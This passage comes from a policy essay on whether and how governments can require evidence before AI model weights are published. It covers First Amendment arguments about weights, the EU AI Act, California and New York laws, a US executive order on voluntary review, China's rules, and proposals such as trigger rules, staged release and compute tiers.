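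Judge Edith Jones dissented, pointing out that the group had already been unable to publish for more than three years and that courts have long treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. She also thought the majority should have asked whether the restriction was lawful before weighing the harms. The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2017, though five judges wanted to. The panel was criticized in a dissent from that refusal for relying on a "mere assertion" of a national security interest.

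This objection is serious because almost any popular file will stay online forever, so permanence alone cannot distinguish a dangerous file from an embarrassing one. If permanence and an official's word were enough, a government could block any digital publication by citing national security. A court also needs evidence of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The majority gave its own view of the danger, that the world was not yet "awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms", but did not require proof that anyone had used the files in a crime.

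The courts never settled whether the files were speech. In July 2018 the State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish them. The group posted files on July 27, and people downloaded more copies before a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement four days later at the request of several states. In 2020 control over such files passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post code that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. The restrictions kept Defense Distributed from publishing freely for years, but they never removed the original files from the internet.

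The comparison between gun files and AI models has limits. A gun file contains instructions for making one object, while a model can help with medicine, programming and schoolwork, so blocking a model deprives the public of much more. A judge can read an article about a bomb but needs test results to know what a model can do. Withholding a model may also work for longer, at least until a rival publishes a similar one. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model, while anyone with the right skills could design another plastic pistol.

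### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, but no court has settled whether model weights count as speech. The argument began with computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, challenged export controls that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again.

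In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, law professor Rozenshtein (2024) accepts that source code can be speech but argues that model weights usually are not. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert cannot learn much by reading billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock is not speech even though handing one to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

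Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), arguing that a model's weights are an encoded collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, much as an editor does, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would express a different view of the world from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can itself be protected expression. People can't read a model's weights, but Paradis points out that they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the music on it is still protected.

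The compact disc is an imperfect comparison, because it plays the song the musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges the difference but sees no reason for it to matter under existing law. The argument about editing is stronger when a government objects to a model's political opinions than when it objects to a measured ability to design a pathogen, because few developers would claim to have included that ability as a message.

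Other arguments start from what models produce. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that this right protects AI outputs. The legal scholar Peter Salib replies that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker, and would give outputs the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Even a strong right to use models would not clearly include a right to download them. Rozenshtein notes that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights, although hosted services work poorly for people who must keep their data private.

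### What each answer would require a government to prove

Suppose again that a developer plans to publish the pathogen model next week.

| If courts treat weights as | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| A product or machine | Whatever the statute requires, plus a rational reason for the law |
| Code with both a function and a message | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a rule no broader than that aim needs |
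| Pure speech | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule, and for an order blocking one release, probably direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

If weights are a product, Congress could choose any of the standards it has used for chemicals and drugs. It could let an agency block the pathogen model based on its test results, or require the developer to rule out the danger first.

Under the middle standard, the test results would still matter a great deal, but the government would also need to show that blocking the release would reduce the harm. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said that under this standard the harms must be real rather than conjectural, and the law must reduce them directly and materially. A developer could respond by pointing to an already published model that gives users the same help. Publishers of code can still lose when a court treats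 the code as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

The pathogen model would be a hard case if weights are pure speech. The government could easily show that publication cannot be undone, but it would struggle to show direct and immediate harm, because someone else would first have to download the model, decide to attack and succeed in a laboratory. A judge who applied Stewart's test literally might therefore allow the release, while one who reasoned like Warren might block it because the possible harm is so grave. Paradis points out that the government has sometimes won national security cases even under strict standards.

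Who carries the burden in court can depend on procedure as much as on what counts as speech. In the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases, the government asked for the order and therefore had to justify it. Defense Distributed was already subject to a licensing rule, so it had to ask the court for relief and justify that request. A licence for open-weight models could put developers in the same position. But in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because a law with such protections is more likely to survive however courts decide that question.

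The government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 made these questions more urgent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called for lawyers to find good test cases for treating frontier AI as protected expression. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

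Mark and Scher are more optimistic about the First Amendment. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, and that an approval system could survive even if it does. They expect more trouble from administrative law, since Congress would have to pass a new statute and agencies would then have to write rules quickly enough to keep up.

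## When do today's AI rules demand evidence?

None of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to get government approval before publishing a model's weights. Several require evidence before or on the day of release, but they differ in what officials can do with it. The American and Chinese governments check hosted models more closely than published weights, although only hosted models can still be withdrawn after release.

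| Rules | Earliest evidence | Who produces it | Can officials block a release? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice before or during training; risk assessment before release | Developer | Yes, but no approval step | Full duties for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | By release day | Developer | No | Same duties as hosted models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | By release day | Developer | No | Same duties as hosted models |
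| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Government, with access from the developer | No, because review is voluntary | Reportedly exempt |
| China's generative AI measures | Before a public service opens | Service provider | Yes, for services in China | Covered when someone offers them as a public service |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Before training | Developer, later also auditors | Yes, through the courts | Covered |

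### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an enforceable standard for evidence before release. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was scheduled to gain the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold because of their abilities or reach.

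A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can give notice before the model exists. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

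The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence have less paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and agree not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by release day, though the office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. The delay matters little for a hosted model, but in those three weeks people would download an open-weight model as popular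 as gpt-oss-120b about two million times.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model has injured anyone. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build from models, and these definitions don't fit published weights well. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, which a developer could partly do by deleting its own download page. Recalling a system means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of these to copies other people have downloaded. The power to request a recall applies to developers,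 so a request would not by itself oblige Hugging Face to delist anything. National authorities can act separately against products built on the model.

The power to restrict availability looks more useful, since the Commission could try to use it between the early notice and the release. It would have to act quickly, because the Act imposes no waiting period and a developer may publish the weights while officials are still reading its report. A restriction would also cover only the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already denies rights to people and companies based in the EU, but that doesn't physically stop them from running a copy that someone else downloaded.

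### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

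The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so it covers published weights. But no official decides whether the release may go ahead, so the maker of the pathogen model could disclose the danger and publish the weights on the same day.

The developer's own framework might forbid that. SB 53 in effect makes companies write their own trigger rules, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might not learn that a company had loosened its rule until after the weights were released.

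After release, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The bill that legislators first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

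SB 1047 contained a similar ban and would have required evidence earlier than any rule now in force. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, a concession to open weights. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety without waiting for an injury. Legislators in both states voted for a rule that could have stopped a dangerous release, but neither became law.

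The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The White House's voluntary review

President Trump declined to sign a first version of a federal order on May 21, 2026, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to PBS, the order he signed on June 2 gave the government less time for reviews than some in the industry had expected.

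*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a secret set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners". Trusted partners usually get a model before the public does, so this review comes earlier than news reports suggest when they describe it, as they often do, as 30 days before public release.

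The tests measure only hacking ability. The review would therefore not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking, even if its developer were eager to cooperate.

The order also bars reading its review provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Other laws still apply, and ten days later officials used export controls against Fable 5. Companies therefore have reason to treat the review as less voluntary than it looks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives think skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. The law firm Taft thinks participation may become an industry norm, and another firm, Skadden, advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier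 Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

White House officials went through the resulting framework with AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Ramkumar's sources said the review would cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

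The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. A coalition from the left and right has asked the government to release it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy also makes the exemption hard to judge, because outsiders cannot check its wording.

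There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Open-weight models have trailed the best hosted models in hacking ability by several months, so a government that tests the leading hosted models has a fair idea of what open ones will be able to do next. A review would also delay American open-weight developers while their Chinese competitors published on schedule. Small developers, who may have no staff with security clearances, would find a classified process harder than OpenAI would.

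But an open-weight model that is well behind in hacking would already fall below the capability threshold and need no exemption. The exemption matters only when an open-weight model reaches the threshold, which is when a review before release would be most valuable. MacCarthy's argument for reviewing both kinds of model is strongest in that case.

The phrase "state of the art" is also a problem if it means the best available at the time. The government might review a hosted model in June because it leads the field. An open-weight model that matches it in November may no longer count as state of the art, even though it would give attackers the same capabilities without the safeguards. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem.

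The American and British tests of Kimi K3 showed that it is practical to test an open-weight model in advance. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, is not part of the White House framework, and an American developer could provide access just as easily.

The exemption may not be permanent. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says open-weight models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities. If officials learned of the breakthrough from a published model, they would be too late to review that model before its release, though they could still review its successors.

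### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. In practice, a company needs clearance before offering a chatbot to the public.

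A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions. Many of them concern political and other forbidden content, so a foreign government can learn little from a passing result about whether a model helps with weapons or hacking.

China's rules do not cover research and development that does not serve the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore put a model's weights on an international website without the assessment it would need for a chatbot at home, although a Chinese company that later builds a public service on those weights has to comply. This makes sense for a government mainly concerned with what its citizens read, since it can supervise the services they use, but it does little about a foreign attacker who downloads the weights. The rules would have to change before China could take part in the global testing that Amodei wants.

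### Two official findings on open weights

The American government has twice set out how it weighs the dangers of published model weights against their benefits. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded in its *Recommendations* that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restricting the weights then or to rule out ever doing so.

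Advocates on either side can cite part of that finding, but in practice it put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA also argued that an immediate ban would prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified.

Still, NTIA wanted officials to watch for leading indicators rather than wait for injuries, and to track even unlikely risks. Leading indicators are early signs of what open-weight models will be able to do. The most important one was what hosted models could already do, and NTIA recommended compulsory audits of some hosted models where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for deciding which open-weight models to test before release. It reasoned that restrictions work best before a capability appears in published weights, because removing it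 later may be impossible.

NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Without that capacity, a policy of watching and then acting in effect just lets developers publish their models.

Six months later, another part of the Commerce Department took a different approach and acted on forecasts of harm without waiting for an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. Officials cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

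The rule excluded all published weights. The bureau's reason, quoted in the forum essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the economic and social benefits of publishing such weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were weaker than the best open-weight model, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

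A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one laboratory in China, and officials would normally have refused it, but the company could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The bureau could defend this difference on the grounds that open-weight models at the time were weaker than the best closed ones. But the exclusion for published weights had no upper limit, so it would also have covered a far more dangerous model.

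Excluding weaker closed models made more sense on its own terms, because nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. It also meant that every stronger open-weight release would exempt more closed models from control. The EU's code of practice similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one can be downloaded. Both provisions follow the logic of marginal risk, with a baseline that rises as stronger open-weight models are released.

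The rule never affected weights in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later the rule was still legally in force, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chips and computing power due for publication on November 19, formally rescinded the earlier rule. The finding about benefits and risks is therefore now only a record of what officials thought in January 2025.

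### Trigger rules and the time they need

NTIA's plan had the basic structure of a trigger rule. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses in advance. When an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider using one of those responses. The word "consider" leaves officials free to do nothing, which makes the rule more flexible and less predictable than an automatic one.

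Whether such a trigger can fire before publication depends on what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. The government has to finish three tasks in that time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to make a restriction binding < runway

If officials need two months to confirm what a new hosted model can do and four more to write a rule, the process takes six months. Given AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking, they would finish somewhere between one month early and two months late.

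Government action can take much more or less time than those six months. The Commerce Department took 18 months to rescind an export rule it had already stopped enforcing, while the order against Fable 5 took effect within hours. The difference depends largely on whether officials already have the legal power to act and feel any urgency. This supports Transformer's argument for putting the legal framework in place early.

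There may also be no earlier hosted model to serve as a warning if the first company to develop a dangerous capability publishes the model's weights at once. Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 shows that large American companies with hosted products may do this too.

In that case, the trigger has to be a test of the model itself, followed by a pause long enough for someone to act on the result. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information or go to court to stop the deal. With a similar pause for the most capable open-weight models, developers could publish without approval if officials did nothing. To block a release, the government would have to prove its case to a judge, which would also help the law meet constitutional objections to licensing.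 The June order already uses a period of up to 30 days, but only for developers who volunteer.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the weights of progressively larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse, and it could have held back the largest version if the smaller ones had caused trouble. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls this approach unworkable for open weights because a file spreads instantly once it is online, but that problem affects only the versions already released.

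With staging by size, the earlier releases give no warning of a dangerous ability that appears only in the largest version. Staging by access avoids this because the developer can offer the full model from the start, first as a hosted service, then as weights shared with vetted researchers, and finally as published weights. The trigger can fire at any point before publication. Sharing the weights with researchers risks a leak, though. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

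A staged release also needs a stated rule for which findings would stop it or change the plan; otherwise, the hosted stage only delays publication. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days and then published it as planned. NTIA listed hosted-only access among the restrictions a government could impose. A regulator could also set the length of the hosted stage according to the danger in question.

### Sorting models into tiers

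Most of these laws use computing power to decide which models deserve attention. Its great advantage is timing, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Its accuracy is much worse. A rough estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. *The Open Weight Paradox* gives those figures for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model from December 2024:

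6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The EU can still designate a model below its threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, but California's law doesn't allow this.

Models also become more efficient over time. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the previous generation's 70-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks, and that some specialized biology models are much smaller than general ones. Governor Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

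Tiers based on measured ability are more accurate, but nobody can measure a model before it exists, so the two methods work best in sequence. A low computing threshold, or a plan to train on sensitive biological data, could oblige a developer to run a few inexpensive tests. A worrying result would lead to fuller tests and the pause before publication. Most small developers would then have to run only the first tests, and a small model with a dangerous speciality would still be covered even if it was cheap to train. The requirements could take effect in time for any model whose developer obeyed the law, though a regulator would have trouble finding a small laboratory that ignored it.

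### A safe harbour in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American companies to publish more open-weight models. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In the institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting this protection only to companies that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

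Because the check comes before publication, an evaluator who found a danger could hold up the release while the developer still had the only copies. The schedule would also give evaluators months of notice that a model was coming, so they could prepare a proper trial. A company whose model failed the evaluation could still release a version trained without the dangerous material, if such methods prove reliable in large models.

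But the schedule also gives a company a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because it would lose its legal protection if it missed the month it had promised for a release. To counter this, the law would need to let someone other than the company choose the evaluator, and to excuse a missed deadline when a failed test caused the delay.

The bargain binds only companies that want the antitrust protection. An American start-up that didn't want to cooperate with its rivals could publish whatever it liked, and so could Moonshot. The bargain would work better as an addition to a compulsory test than as a replacement for one.
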